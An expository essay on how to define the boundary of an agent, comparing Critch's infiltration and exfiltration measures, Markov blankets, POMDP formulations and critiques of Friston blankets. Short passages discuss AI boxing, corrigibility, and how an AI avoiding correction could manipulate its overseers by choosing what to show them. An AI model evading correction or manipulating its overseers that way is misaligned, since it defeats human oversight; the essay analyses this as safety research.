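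Infiltration and exfiltration don't support this conclusion. If the twins are deterministic copies, the first twin's next state follows from its own present state, so the second twin's state adds nothing and infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is also zero, because knowing the second twin's state is enough to know what is inside the first. By Critch's own measures, then, there is a perfect boundary between them. But the twins are not independent at a single instant, since the viscera of one give information about the viscera of the other. Drawing the boundary around both twins may be good advice, but it needs a different test from the one in Part 3a.

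### Through the senses or through the wall

Critch developed the definition with AI safety in mind, and the split is meant to distinguish influencing a system through its inputs from breaching its boundary. One application is AI boxing, the attempt to confine an AI system so that it can affect the world only through chosen channels. Critch advises defining the box by information flow rather than by anyone's preferences. Different observers can measure the information two variables share and get the same answer, whereas they have to infer preferences from behaviour.

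Corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let its makers correct it, involves two boundaries. The system has to open its own boundary so that people can stop it or rewrite its code. It also has to respect the boundary around the people deciding whether to correct it, by not tampering with their perceptions, actions or thoughts.

A system can open its boundary without harm. Critch imagines two paramecia, single-celled organisms that sometimes exchange DNA. If each one's decision rule leads it to open its boundary, DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. For Critch, a violation is a crossing that doesn't respect the decision rule of the system it enters.

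*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a simplified restatement of Critch's definition, drops this qualification and equates violations with infiltration. Light that reaches your brain through your eyes is not a violation. A virus that gets in without your having any say is leakage, which people try to reduce. But the simpler definition would count an operation you had asked for as a violation, so Critch's handling of the paramecia seems better.

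Neither version deals with harm that arrives through the proper channel. A swindler who tells you a convincing lie affects you only through your ears, so infiltration is zero. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries»* objected that it is little comfort that an attacker can take you over only through your inputs, and the post's author agreed. This gap matters for corrigibility because an AI system that wanted to avoid correction could do a lot by choosing what to show people. The measures can establish that the system used the screen, but we need another standard to judge whether what it displayed was manipulative.

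### Leaks that the usual run of events conceals

Conditional mutual information depends on how often each state occurs. In the four-bit world, E was a fair coin. If E is instead 1 in only one step out of a hundred, the environment still writes directly on the viscera in one step out of five, but infiltration falls from 0.108 bits to about 0.013. If E never varied, infiltration would be zero.

Critch defines the measures relative to a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. If there is one correct distribution, rare events are weighted by their real frequency. But anyone calculating infiltration for a cell or a simulated creature has to choose a distribution, and a creature that drifts through an empty world may seem to have an excellent boundary only because nothing has tested it.

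A more troubling case arises when the sensor is accurate. Suppose a coin toss permanently fixes E at the start, and the sensor matches E from the beginning. If the wall is then removed entirely and V′ copies E at every step, the environment completely determines the viscera by a forbidden route. Yet infiltration is zero, because the sensor's value already reveals E.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, identify this as a general fault of conditional mutual information as a measure of causal strength. If one cause is a copy of another, conditioning on the second hides the effect of the first, however strong it is. They propose several requirements for such a measure. One is that when X is the only cause of Y and nothing else connects them, the strength of the arrow should equal the mutual information between them. Another is that the strength should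 depend only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed. In the example, E is the only direct cause of V′, so by these requirements the arrow from E has a strength of one bit. Their own measure compares the actual probabilities with those that would result if an intervention corrupted the arrow.

Janzing and colleagues also distinguish the influence a variable actually has from the influence it could have. The potential influence is the *channel capacity*, the most information the connection could carry with the best mix of inputs. In the four-bit world, the leak has a capacity of about 0.114 bits whether or not E is usually 0. They prefer actual influence, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. For a box or a firewall, potential influence seems more relevant, since an attacker can send whatever inputs work best,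 including ones that otherwise almost never occur.

Covering the sensor, or setting it by hand to the wrong value, would expose the missing wall if the viscera still followed the environment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) base a definition of agency on tests of this kind. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects on the world. DeepMind's summary of the work (2022) describes the resulting algorithms as an experimental process for assessing whether a system contains an agent. Such a definition is based on responsiveness rather than a wall, so it would complement infiltration more than replace it.

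Searches that rely only on observation have a related problem. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, wrote a program that groups variables by how much information they share and tests whether each group has a blanket, within a small tolerance. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer groups. It then sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal. Zarncke tested it on simple simulated controllers in a shared environment. Controllers that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into a single agent. The method also treats separate solar panels that respond identically to the sun as one agent. Critch wanted the twins to count as one agent too, but the panels are grouped only because they have a common cause. Zarncke notes that intervening on the simulation would reveal its causal structure, and leaves that for later work.

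### Things that move, and what an action changes

Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, objected that a Markov blanket can't mark the boundary of anything that moves in response to its surroundings. Suppose the variables are the contents of small cells of space at particular times. A grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees, so no fixed set of cells contains the grasshopper and nothing else in both cases.

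The reply is that a blanket can consist of any quantities computable from the state of the world, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* records that Demski changed his mind about the objection. Critch's definition already allows such quantities, since his four variables are functions of the world's state.

But Demski pointed out a problem with the freedom. Critch wants to talk about inputs and outputs, which are causal notions. A quantity that we choose only because it makes two other quantities independent may not have the causal properties that an input or output needs.

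The four-bit world, with its fair coin, supports his claim. We can define a new bit F that is 0 when E matches A and 1 when they differ. A and F together determine E, so V, A, P and F describe the world one-to-one, just as V, A, P and E do. Infiltration is still 0.108 bits and exfiltration is still zero. The next question is what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

- If we change A and hold E fixed, the next sensor reading stays the same, because the sensor copies E.
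- If we change A and hold F fixed, E has to change as well, and the next sensor reading flips.

In the first description, the action has no effect on what the system perceives next, while in the second, the action controls it. Both descriptions have the same probabilities and the same infiltration and exfiltration, so these measures can't be used to determine which description is right. Someone who could flip the action bit would find out immediately. This complicates Critch's use of the active boundary in decision theory, where the aim is to work out what a different action would have changed. Critch does use Pearl's causal graphs, and if the graph records what happens under interventions, it determines which description is right. The problem remains for anyone who hopes to recover the graph from infiltration and exfiltration alone.

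### Parts of the boundary that both sides control

Scott Garrabrant, whose earlier work on Cartesian frames also divides the world into an agent and an environment, wrote in the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that he had been thinking of the separation as symmetric and that Critch had shown him how important a mistake this was. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant (2022) associates one direction with privacy, which the system maintains by keeping information inside, and the other with free will, which it maintains by keeping outside features from controlling the inside.

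He was less happy with a clean division of the boundary. He pictures a "thick" boundary that belongs to both sides, as the overlap between an inside and an outside that would otherwise be independent. In the comments he suggested defining the active part as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Together they would cover the boundary but might overlap.

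Critch replied that "primarily controlled" already lets the active part be a little passive and the passive part a little active. He proposed assigning each feature to one side using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides credit for a joint result by averaging what each party adds on joining, over every possible order of joining. Garrabrant accepted that he had been responding to an earlier draft, but still thought that forcing each feature onto one side was too approximate, because some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither.

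An example makes his worry precise. Suppose that one feature of the boundary becomes 1 at the next step exactly when V and E now differ, and that V and E are both unpredictable from everything else. Neither V nor E alone gives any information about the feature, but together they determine it. The Shapley value gives each of them half a bit of credit. If we break the tie by calling the feature active, it contributes one bit of infiltration, and if we call it passive, it contributes one bit of exfiltration. Critch's measures would show a leak in either case, although inside and outside have interacted only at the boundary. Under Garrabrant's proposal, the feature would belong to both parts.

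## The view that the interface is stipulated, as in POMDPs

Critch and Garrabrant disagreed about how to classify features of a boundary that both sides control. That question rarely arises in reinforcement learning, because people start by listing the actions and observations when they define a decision problem. For example, a chess program's actions are its legal moves, which can be identified without studying the physics of the computer.

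The standard way to state such a problem is as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP differs from Friston's scheme, although it has a counterpart for each of the scheme's four sets of states. It leaves out several influences that Friston and colleagues permit, and the person stating the problem chooses its labels.

### A thermostat as a decision problem

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define a POMDP by five ingredients:

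- a set of hidden states h;
- a set of actions a;
- a set of observations s;
- a rule κ(h′, s | h, a), which gives the probability of the next hidden state h′ and the observation s, given the present hidden state and action;
- a reward r(h, a), a number for each combination of hidden state and action.

Modellers often split κ into a transition probability for the hidden state and an observation probability for what the agent then sees. Solving the problem means finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

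The agent never sees h. It can summarise its past actions and observations in a *belief* b, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After action a and observation s, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

b′(h′) = Σ_h κ(h′, s | h, a) b(h) / Σ_{h, h″} κ(h″, s | h, a) b(h)

The numerator adds up the ways of reaching h′ and seeing s. The denominator is the total probability of seeing s.

In a simple example, a room is either cold or warm, and its heater is either on or off. With the heater on, a cold room has a 50% chance of being warm at the next step, and a warm room stays warm. With the heater off, a warm room has a 20% chance of being cold at the next step, and a cold room stays cold. A thermometer is right 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for each step the room is warm, minus 0.35 for each step the heater is on.

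Let b be the probability that the room is warm. The probability that it is warm at the next step is 0.5 + 0.5b with heating and 0.8b without. A planner that looks only one step ahead therefore heats when the difference, 0.5 − 0.3b, is more than 0.35, that is, when b is below 0.5. If b is 0.4, the planner heats, and the probability of a warm room rises to 0.7. A warm reading then raises b to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95, and the planner turns the heater off. A cold reading lowers b to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21, and the heater stays on.

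With these numbers, after the first reading the planner always heats when the latest reading is cold and never when it is warm, just as a thermostat with no beliefs would.

### The loop with a memory

A POMDP describes the agent's problem without specifying what kind of system solves it. *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2004) models both the agent and its environment as a Bayesian network unrolled in time. The network has a sensor S, an action A, a memory M and the rest of the environment, R. The environment determines the sensor, and the sensor and memory together determine the action and the next memory. The action and the environment then determine the next environment.

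The hidden state R corresponds to η in the blanket scheme, the observation S to s, the action A to a and the memory M to μ. The drawing includes none of the four influences that the scheme excludes. Friston and colleagues' equations permit twelve direct influences, counting those of a set of states on itself, and the drawing includes seven of them. It omits the influences of observations on the world and on later observations, and those of actions on observations, later actions and memory.

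In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explicitly interpret the arrows as causal mechanisms. This is a stronger claim than saying that the conditional probabilities have a certain form.

Their 2004 experiment illustrates why they treat sensing and acting as one loop. A simulated agent moved around a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its only sensor pointed to the neighbouring cell where the signal was strongest. Klyubin and his co-authors evolved controllers to end each run with as much information as possible about where the agent had started. Controllers that could move freely clearly outperformed those that had to follow the signal. An agent's movements affect what it will sense next, so it can choose what to find out by choosing where to move.

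A variant in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) gives each arrow a probability:

- environment: p(e_t | a_t, e_{t−1})
- sensor: p(s_t | e_t)
- memory: p(m_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, m_t)
- action: p(a_t | m_t)

The first two mechanisms and an initial state make up the environment, and the other two mechanisms make up the agent. This version lets the action influence the next memory, much as the brain may keep a copy of the commands it sends to the muscles. The extra arrow matters only if the agent chooses partly at random, since otherwise the memory already determines the action.

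The agent also doesn't need a memory. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect its later observations, includes a loop in which the action depends only on the current sensor value. An ordinary thermostat fits this loop. Described this way, it has a boundary made up of a sensory state and an active state, but no internal states μ.

### The same thermostat as a blanket

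To apply the blanket scheme, we need equations of motion. Suppose the heater has an element that warms the air, and a controller that adjusts the current smoothly. If we measure every quantity as a deviation from its normal value, set the constants to 1 and leave out the noise, a simple version is:

- room: dT/dt = (c − T) − T
- element: dc/dt = i − (c − T)
- thermometer: ds/dt = T − s
- current: di/dt = μ − i
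- controller: dμ/dt = −s − μ

The room gains heat from the element and loses it to the outdoors. The thermometer drifts towards the room's temperature. When the thermometer is too warm, the controller's output falls, and then the current falls too.

The element can't be an active state, even though it does the heating, because it loses heat to the air and so its rate of change depends directly on T, which is external. We have to count the element as external, along with the room, and treat the current as the active state. With the thermometer as the sensory state and the controller as the internal state, all four exclusions then hold. This is still an idealisation, since the resistance of a real element changes with temperature and so affects the current. If we include that effect, the active state would have to be something closer to the controller, such as the position of a switch.

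In the POMDP, the modeller declares that the actions are "on" and "off". *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* recommends the same choice for a robot, treating the signal sent to the motors as the action and the noisy conversion of that signal into movement as part of the environment. It argues that the agent has to know its own action to learn from it, and it knows only the signal. The Markov blanket and POMDP approaches can therefore draw the line in the same place, but the first bases it on what influences the heater and the second on what the agent needs to know.

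The table sets out the main differences.

| | POMDP with a memory | Blanket scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | the statement of the problem | the equations of motion, once someone has chosen the internal states |
| Time | separate steps, with observations and actions alternating | continuous, with everything changing at once |
| Observation or sensory state | set afresh by the hidden state, and in some models the last action; does not act on the world | has dynamics of its own; may act on the outside |
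| Action or active state | chosen afresh from the memory | has dynamics of its own |
| Effect of actions on the inside | optional | permitted |
| Goal | the reward function | no separate ingredient |

The middle rows matter in practice. The planner can turn the heater from fully off to fully on in one step, but the current in the equations takes time to build up and keeps heating the element for a while after the controller has changed. A large thermometer would also absorb some of the room's heat. The modeller can represent this in the blanket scheme by adding a term in s to the first equation, but in the POMDP has to move the thermometer's temperature into the hidden state, so that the observation becomes a reading of that temperature.

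The models have the same limitation as Aguilera and colleagues' linear systems, in that knowing the current state of the interface does not usually make the two sides independent.

### Taking turns

A POMDP is hard to test for leaks because it alternates between observation and action, while Critch's measures apply to a world that moves from one complete state to the next. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) proves that this loop of observation and action can be put in the form Critch needs, since the memory, action, observation and hidden state at each step together form a Markov chain. So we should be able to calculate the infiltration and exfiltration of an ordinary agent in an ordinary POMDP, and we expect both to be zero.

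In the 2004 drawing, consider a thermostat that is heating because its thermometer reads cold. The chance that the heater will be off at the next step is 50% if the room really is cold and 90% if it is already warm. The state of the room therefore helps to predict the next action, even when we know everything about the thermostat and its present reading, so infiltration is positive. This happens even though the room can affect the heater only through the thermometer, because within one step the room changes, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the thermostat responds to it.

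In the version from *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, a step ends with the observation instead of the action, which reverses the direction of the leak. Infiltration is zero, but exfiltration is positive for any agent that makes real use of its memory, because the present memory helps to determine the next action, which affects the environment before the step ends. If the step ends after the memory or the environment has changed, both measures are positive in general.

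Both leaks disappear if each of the four mechanisms gets its own time step, because each one then respects the exclusions. Someone who wrote the model and knows the order of events can easily make this fix. It is harder for someone who has only a record of the system taken once per cycle, and they would find a leak in a boundary that is sound.

### Moving the boundary

The best argument for treating the interface as stipulated is that people who build learning systems move it all the time, often without changing how the system runs. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game. The game produces a detailed image, a preprocessing step shrinks it, and a neural network uses the smaller image to estimate how good each move is. The program runs in exactly the same way whether we count the shrinking as part of the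 environment, so that the agent observes small images, or as part of the agent, so that it observes large ones.

Some central quantities of the theory nevertheless depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one possible action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't distinguish the two situations and predicts 0.5 in both. If the step that merges A and B belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. If the step belongs to the agent, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 every time. A standard theorem then guarantees a performance of at least 0.5 on the first description and at least −0.5 on the second. The second bound is uninformative when rewards can't be negative.

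Moving the boundary can also change the optimal policy. If we put it far enough out, the agent's observations include the internal state of the game's random number generator, and the game becomes completely predictable. An expert who could read the generator would play very differently from one who saw only the screen. Jiang shows that the first expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner who sees only the screen.

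Moving the boundary changes which policy counts as best and how much an observation is worth, but it doesn't change the average return that a fixed policy earns from the start of the game. Anyone can estimate that return by running the policy many times and averaging the total rewards.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point from boundaries to agency itself. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to those goals. They argue that each condition depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. A Markov blanket is one way to supply the boundary. They illustrate the boundary condition with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, we may count the stick as part of the person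 or as part of the surroundings. The person meets the world at the tip of the stick in the first case and at the palm in the second.

They call these choices arbitrary, which I think goes further than their examples do. The stick example shows that several boundaries are reasonable, not that any boundary will do. Someone who regards the split as a physical fact can accept several boundaries, as Friston does. In Jiang's video game, too, every candidate boundary lies along a single chain, from the game's memory to the screen, the smaller image and the network. Wherever we cut this chain, the screen influences the network's estimates and the estimates do not change the present screen, so the direction of influence does not depend on our choice.

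The argument for stipulation is stronger when we can also choose which variables count as actions and which as observations. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that this distinction can shift as an agent gains control over its environment and comes to understand it. For example, we might call a left turn an observation when a learner driver watches what the car does, and an action once the driver is experienced. The new label describes a change in the driver's skill, because the connection between the steering wheel and the tyres stays the same.

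### Getting the interface from a larger process

The modeller doesn't always have to supply the actions and observations separately. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, start with only two interacting processes, a memory and an environment, and derive the rest. Two states of the environment count as the same perception if, whatever the present memory, they give the same probabilities for the next memory:

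p(m′ | m, e₁) = p(m′ | m, e₂) for every m and m′

If a controller responds one way to every temperature below 19 degrees and another way to every temperature above it, it has only two perceptions, "below" and "above". Similarly, actions group together memory states that have the same effect on the environment. Adding these perception and action variables doesn't change the probabilities of the original two processes.

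This removes much of the freedom. Once we choose which process is the memory and which is the environment, the dynamics determine what the agent perceives and does. But, as in the blanket scheme, swapping the two turns every perception into an action. In this construction, a perception is also just a feature of the environment's current state and has no dynamics of its own, whereas the thermometer in the flow equations does.

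Biehl and Polani think two fixed processes are too restrictive for many things that might be agents. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their eight neighbours. A small pattern called a glider travels across the grid, so no fixed set of cells contains it. Demski raised the same problem about the grasshopper. Biehl and Polani therefore define actions for patterns. Roughly, a pattern acts if another pattern could have occupied the same cells, in exactly the same surroundings, and become something different at the next step. Applying the definition requires a list of the patterns that count as entities, and they describe this list as a largely independent choice.

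In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) go further and make the agent a finite part of its world. They study agents that must keep learning because the world will always be too large for them. Their world is a single deterministic process, such as the Game of Life, that can carry out any computation.

They define a *boundaried Markov process* as a region whose next state depends only on the region itself and on a finite set of other cells, called its boundary. For a single cell in the Game of Life, the boundary is its eight neighbours. To predict the cell's state two steps ahead, you need the 24 other cells in the surrounding five-by-five square. So the boundary depends on the time scale and usually grows as you look further ahead.

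An embedded agent has input cells, output cells and internal cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are exactly the boundary of the internal cells, for some number of steps, then the agent faces a POMDP. Its inputs are the observations, its outputs are the actions, and its internal cells are the memory. This improves on stipulating the interface, because the world's rules determine whether a given set of cells satisfies the condition.

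The condition still doesn't amount to the split between sensory and active states, because it covers only influence entering the agent and doesn't require all influence leaving the agent to pass through the output cells. In the Game of Life, neighbours influence each other, so an internal cell directly influences any input cell next to it, but internal states must not directly influence sensory states. The theorem still holds because its proof takes the hidden state to be the state of the whole world, including the agent. The hidden state therefore no longer corresponds to η, which contains only what is outside the agent. A POMDP can describe an agent's situation correctly even when there is no directed interface between the agent and the rest of the world.

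### When does a machine count as solving a POMDP?

Biehl and Virgo ask when a physical system counts as solving a POMDP. They assume that a *stochastic Moore machine* has already been identified, so they do not try to find the system's boundary. A stochastic Moore machine is a device with inputs, an internal state that changes in response to them (possibly at random), and an output that depends only on the internal state.

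The next thing to supply is a POMDP whose observations are the machine's inputs and whose actions are its outputs. The last is an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns to each internal state m a belief ψ(m) about the hidden state. The machine then has to pass two tests:

- whenever an input takes the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) must be the belief that Bayes' theorem gives, starting from ψ(m);
- the output in state m must be the optimal action for the belief ψ(m).

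Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent if the machine passes both tests. The first test applies only to inputs that are possible under the POMDP.

The ordinary thermostat fails the first test on the unreliable-thermometer problem. The correct probability that the room is warm is 12.5% after a long run of cold readings, but about 28% after a single cold reading that follows a long run of warm ones. Both histories leave the thermostat in the same state, "on", which can stand for only one belief. The thermostat therefore behaves exactly like the planner without tracking the planner's beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead interprets only a system's outward behaviour, so its approach can't treat the planner and the thermostat differently.

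Suppose instead we interpret the thermostat using a POMDP with a perfect thermometer. The state "on" stands for certainty that the room is cold, and "off" for certainty that it is warm. Every reading leads to the right belief, and with a discount factor of 0.9, heating only when the room is cold is the optimal policy. So the thermostat passes both tests, even though its real thermometer is wrong 10% of the time.

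Biehl and Virgo's tests deliberately depend only on the machine, so an agent's reasoning can be consistent while its model of the world is mistaken. They contrast this with Friston's theory, in which the model comes from the dynamics of the actual external states and so can't differ from them. Their definition is stricter in that it requires exact Bayesian updating, whereas Friston's theory allows approximations. Their definition also allows a machine with no outputs to be interpreted as influencing the hidden state, though such "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

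But the freedom to choose the POMDP makes the tests very easy to pass. Any Moore machine whose state changes without randomness can pass them. The hidden state can be a copy of the machine's own state, changing by the same rule in response to random inputs, and the reward can be 1 whenever the action is the output that the machine would give in that state. If ψ assigns to each machine state the certainty that the hidden state is its copy, the machine updates its beliefs perfectly and always acts optimally. Even a doorbell passes, when interpreted as an agent that is certain whether someone has pressed it and is rewarded for ringing if they have.

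Abel and colleagues similarly observe that a rock can count as having the goal of rolling down a hill. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as an example of what an answer might look like and don't claim that it separates agents from everything else. To separate them, we would need a reason to prefer some POMDPs to others. We would also need a reason to treat the button as the doorbell's input and the ringing as its output, since the definition takes both as given.

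## The view that the labels belong to the modeller

A doorbell can count as an agent only after someone decides that the button is its input and the ringing its output. Bruineberg and colleagues think much the same happens when researchers find sensory and active states in nature. A researcher draws a model, calls one part of it internal, and labels the neighbouring parts by a rule. The labels are then correct for the model, but showing that they are correct for the cell or the brain requires a further argument.

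### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of Markov blanket. A *Pearl blanket* is the original tool, a set of variables that simplifies inference in a model. A *Friston blanket* is a boundary that is supposed to exist in the world, between an organism and its surroundings, with a sensory part and an active part. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston and others came to treat the modelling tool as a real boundary of this kind.

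Pearl blankets and Friston blankets belong to different research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an animal uses a model to work out something hidden. For example, neuroscientists record people's brain activity and eye movements to infer which model of a scene their brains are using. Pearl blankets may appear in the scientists' model or in the brain's, but neither would mark the boundary between the person and the environment. Friston blankets are needed for "inference within a model", in which the researcher represents agent and environment as parts of one network and asks when one part comes to infer the state of the other.

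Bruineberg and his co-authors find that many writers shift from treating a Markov blanket as a way of describing a system to treating it as part of the system. Allen and Friston (2018) write that a system's boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket, which commits them to very little. On the next page, they write that the system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". A preprint of Bruineberg and colleagues' article has a better example. Ramstead and co-authors (2019) write that blankets are "a result of the system's dynamics", but later describe "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". These statements conflict, because a blanket produced by the system's dynamics should not need anyone to place it.

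This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to use blankets to find the edge of an organism. Pearl blankets are well established, but they don't determine where anything ends. Friston blankets would determine it only with extra premises about how the model corresponds to the world, and those premises, rather than the blanket itself, would then justify the boundary.

### The hammer and the knee

When a doctor taps the tendon below your kneecap, the tap stretches a thigh muscle, a nerve carries the signal to motor neurons in the spinal cord, and these make the muscle contract. You can also kick on purpose. Bruineberg and colleagues represent both cases in a simple Bayesian network. The doctor's intention leads to the hammer strike, and the patient's intention leads to a motor command from the brain. Either the strike or the command can activate the spinal neurons, which move the leg. A kick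 from someone else can also move the leg.

Under Friston's 2013 test, a blanket state is sensory if an external state influences it directly, and active otherwise. The table shows the results of this test for the whole network, first with the motor command as the internal state and then with the spinal neurons.

| | Motor command internal | Spinal neurons internal |
|---|---|---|
| doctor's intention | external | external |
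| hammer strike | sensory | sensory |
| patient's intention | active | external |
| motor command | internal | sensory |
| spinal neurons | active | internal |
| leg movement | external | active |
| someone else's kick | external | active |

Five of the seven labels depend on whether the motor command or the spinal neurons are chosen as the internal state, although the network is the same. The hammer is in the blanket under both choices. When the motor command is the internal state, the hammer is included because it and the command both act on the spinal neurons, and Pearl's rule includes the other parents of a variable's children. The doctor's hammer is then part of the patient's interface with the world. When the spinal neurons are the internal state, the active states include a stranger's kick as well as the movement of the patient's own leg.

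The kick is active only because nothing in the drawing causes it. If we add the stranger's intention, which is external, the kick becomes sensory, even though nothing about the leg, the nerves or the stranger has changed. The label also depends on which definition is used. The preprint quotes several papers that define sensory states as the parents of internal states. If the motor command is the internal state, the patient's intention is sensory by that definition but active by the 2013 test. The hammer is not a parent of the motor command, so the parent-based definition gives it no label.

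An obvious reply is that the drawing is too crude, because it leaves out the tendon the hammer hits and the sensory nerve. If we add them, the nerve takes the hammer's place in the blanket, which is much more sensible. Bruineberg and colleagues, following Anderson (2017), answer that we can always find a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse, so there is no natural place to stop. This objection seems less damaging than the one about the kick. Every step between the hammer and the spinal neurons has a cause further out, so wherever we stop, the last step counts as a sensory state, not an active one.

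The kick is a harder case for the realist. Under Friston and colleagues' later equations, a state with no causes in the drawing meets the conditions for both sensory and active states, so choosing between the labels requires a fuller drawing. The realist therefore has to appeal to the complete network of influences. But statisticians choosing between Bayesian networks usually look for the simplest one that accounts for the data, and the data limit what it can contain. For example, a brain scan that averages over many thousands of neurons can't reveal a blanket around one of them.

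Friston's simulated soup has a milder form of the same problem. He built his matrix of influences from the electrochemical interactions alone, although the subsystems also push and pull on each other mechanically. Bruineberg and colleagues say he gives no reason for this choice and that a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a very different matrix.

### Flexible labels and causal models

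A commentary published alongside the article objects to this flexibility. Researchers have drawn Friston blankets around single neurons, eyes, brains and whole organisms, each time changing what counts as internal, external, sensory or active. The commentators consider this confused because it lets researchers use causal notions without committing to a causal model.

In their example, you come home and find the light on. You can infer that someone else is in, but not if you turned the light on yourself. Someone who knew only that lights and occupants tend to go together would draw the same conclusion in both cases. To avoid this mistake, you have to treat your own action as coming from outside the system you are reasoning about. Even rats distinguish a light that signals food from one they have caused by pressing a lever.

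The commentators point out that one agent's intervention is just an event in the world for another agent. They conclude that the boundary depends on the modeller's goal, and that the blankets relevant to cognition are those in an agent's own model of itself and its surroundings. But something can be relative to an agent without being relative to a modeller. A town can be north of one village and south of another, whatever anyone's goals are. Your flick of the switch is an action for you and an event for your neighbour, and that may likewise be true whatever the modeller's goals are.

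In the comments on *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Demski raised a similar objection to choosing variables without regard to a causal graph. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that causal models can help, but deny that adding one turns a Pearl blanket into a Friston blanket. The rules of Conway's Game of Life describe causes on its grid, but they describe causes in our world only if someone establishes that the grid is a good model of something in it. The same is true of the arrows in a diagram of an organism.

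### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, object to the step that follows the labelling. They argue that the free energy principle is only a way of extending Bayesian inference to every domain, and that the blanket makes this possible. Once someone has divided a system into an inside, an outside and a blanket, they can redescribe the inside's behaviour as inference about the outside.

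A small calculation illustrates how easy this is. Take Da Costa and colleagues' Gaussian system of an outside η, a blanket b and an inside μ. The averages of η and μ for a given blanket state are

E(η | b) = −b/2 and E(μ | b) = −b/2

When b is 1, both averages are −0.5. The average inside state therefore always equals the best estimate of the outside possible from the blanket, so we can say the inside encodes a belief about the outside.

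But three weights in a row, joined by springs and jostled at random, can have exactly these statistics if the outer two are also tethered to fixed points and we measure the middle weight's displacement in the opposite direction. Each end weight then has an equally good "belief" about the other, although nothing in the row has learned anything. The description is accurate, but it adds nothing to an explanation based on the springs.

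Raja and colleagues also argue that active inference, the theory of perception and action built on the principle, presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. This applies to the split because a theorist who begins by assuming that some states are sensory and others active can't then claim to have found that the system senses and acts.

Supporters of the principle acknowledge that they impose the partition. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) states that the partition is what "licences our analogy with Bayesian inference". Beck and Ramstead write that the standard formulation starts from the equations of statistical physics "with Markov blanket structure imposed". This is legitimate, since mathematicians routinely impose conditions and study whatever satisfies them. It becomes misleading only if someone then claims that everything satisfies the condition, or that satisfying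 it is an interesting form of cognition. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to Raja and his co-authors, accepts that their argument is valid but rejects one of its premises, and refers to later work on the principle for a convincing answer.

Pearson takes the worry to be that a blanket can be imposed on almost any system after the fact, which would make the claims hard to falsify. Pearson answers it by separating two uses of the term. If "Markov blanket" means the edge of any bounded, lasting thing that exchanges material with its surroundings, the simulated chemical spots trivially have blankets. If it means conditional independence, the claim can fail, and it did fail for the thin boundaries around the spots. The choice of statistics also mattered, because a linear measure made the flow across a spot's edge appear to remove about 38% of the dependence instead of adding to it.

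The trick therefore works for thick blankets, which diffusion produces around any region of the mixture, but not for thin ones, which an investigator has to find. Pearson declines to say that the spots perform even approximate inference.

### What the replies answer

Some defenders welcome the abundance of blankets. The philosopher Andy Clark (2017), whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, holds that a blanket indicates "some kind of boundary", and that such boundaries can overlap and move over time. Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018) go further and say we can think of any system with a blanket as a "rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'".

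This answers the complaint that the reflex network has more than one partition. A spinal circuit and a whole patient may both be systems with real boundaries, as a county and a country are. But it doesn't explain why the hammer should be inside either boundary, and it is more vulnerable to Raja's charge, because every extra blanket adds another supposed agent. Clark's version also assumes that a blanket in the model corresponds to something definite in the world, and Bruineberg and his co-authors want an argument for that assumption.

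Others give up the claim that blankets are real boundaries in the world. In their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues count Andrews, Hipólito and van Es, and Ramstead as thoroughgoing instrumentalists, who treat blankets as devices for building models. Andrews calls their use a "mere modelling gambit" that needs further assumptions before it yields anything testable. This view avoids confusing a model with the system it describes. It also weakens the objection that the approach only redescribes a system as if it were making inferences, because instrumentalists aim to do no more than that.

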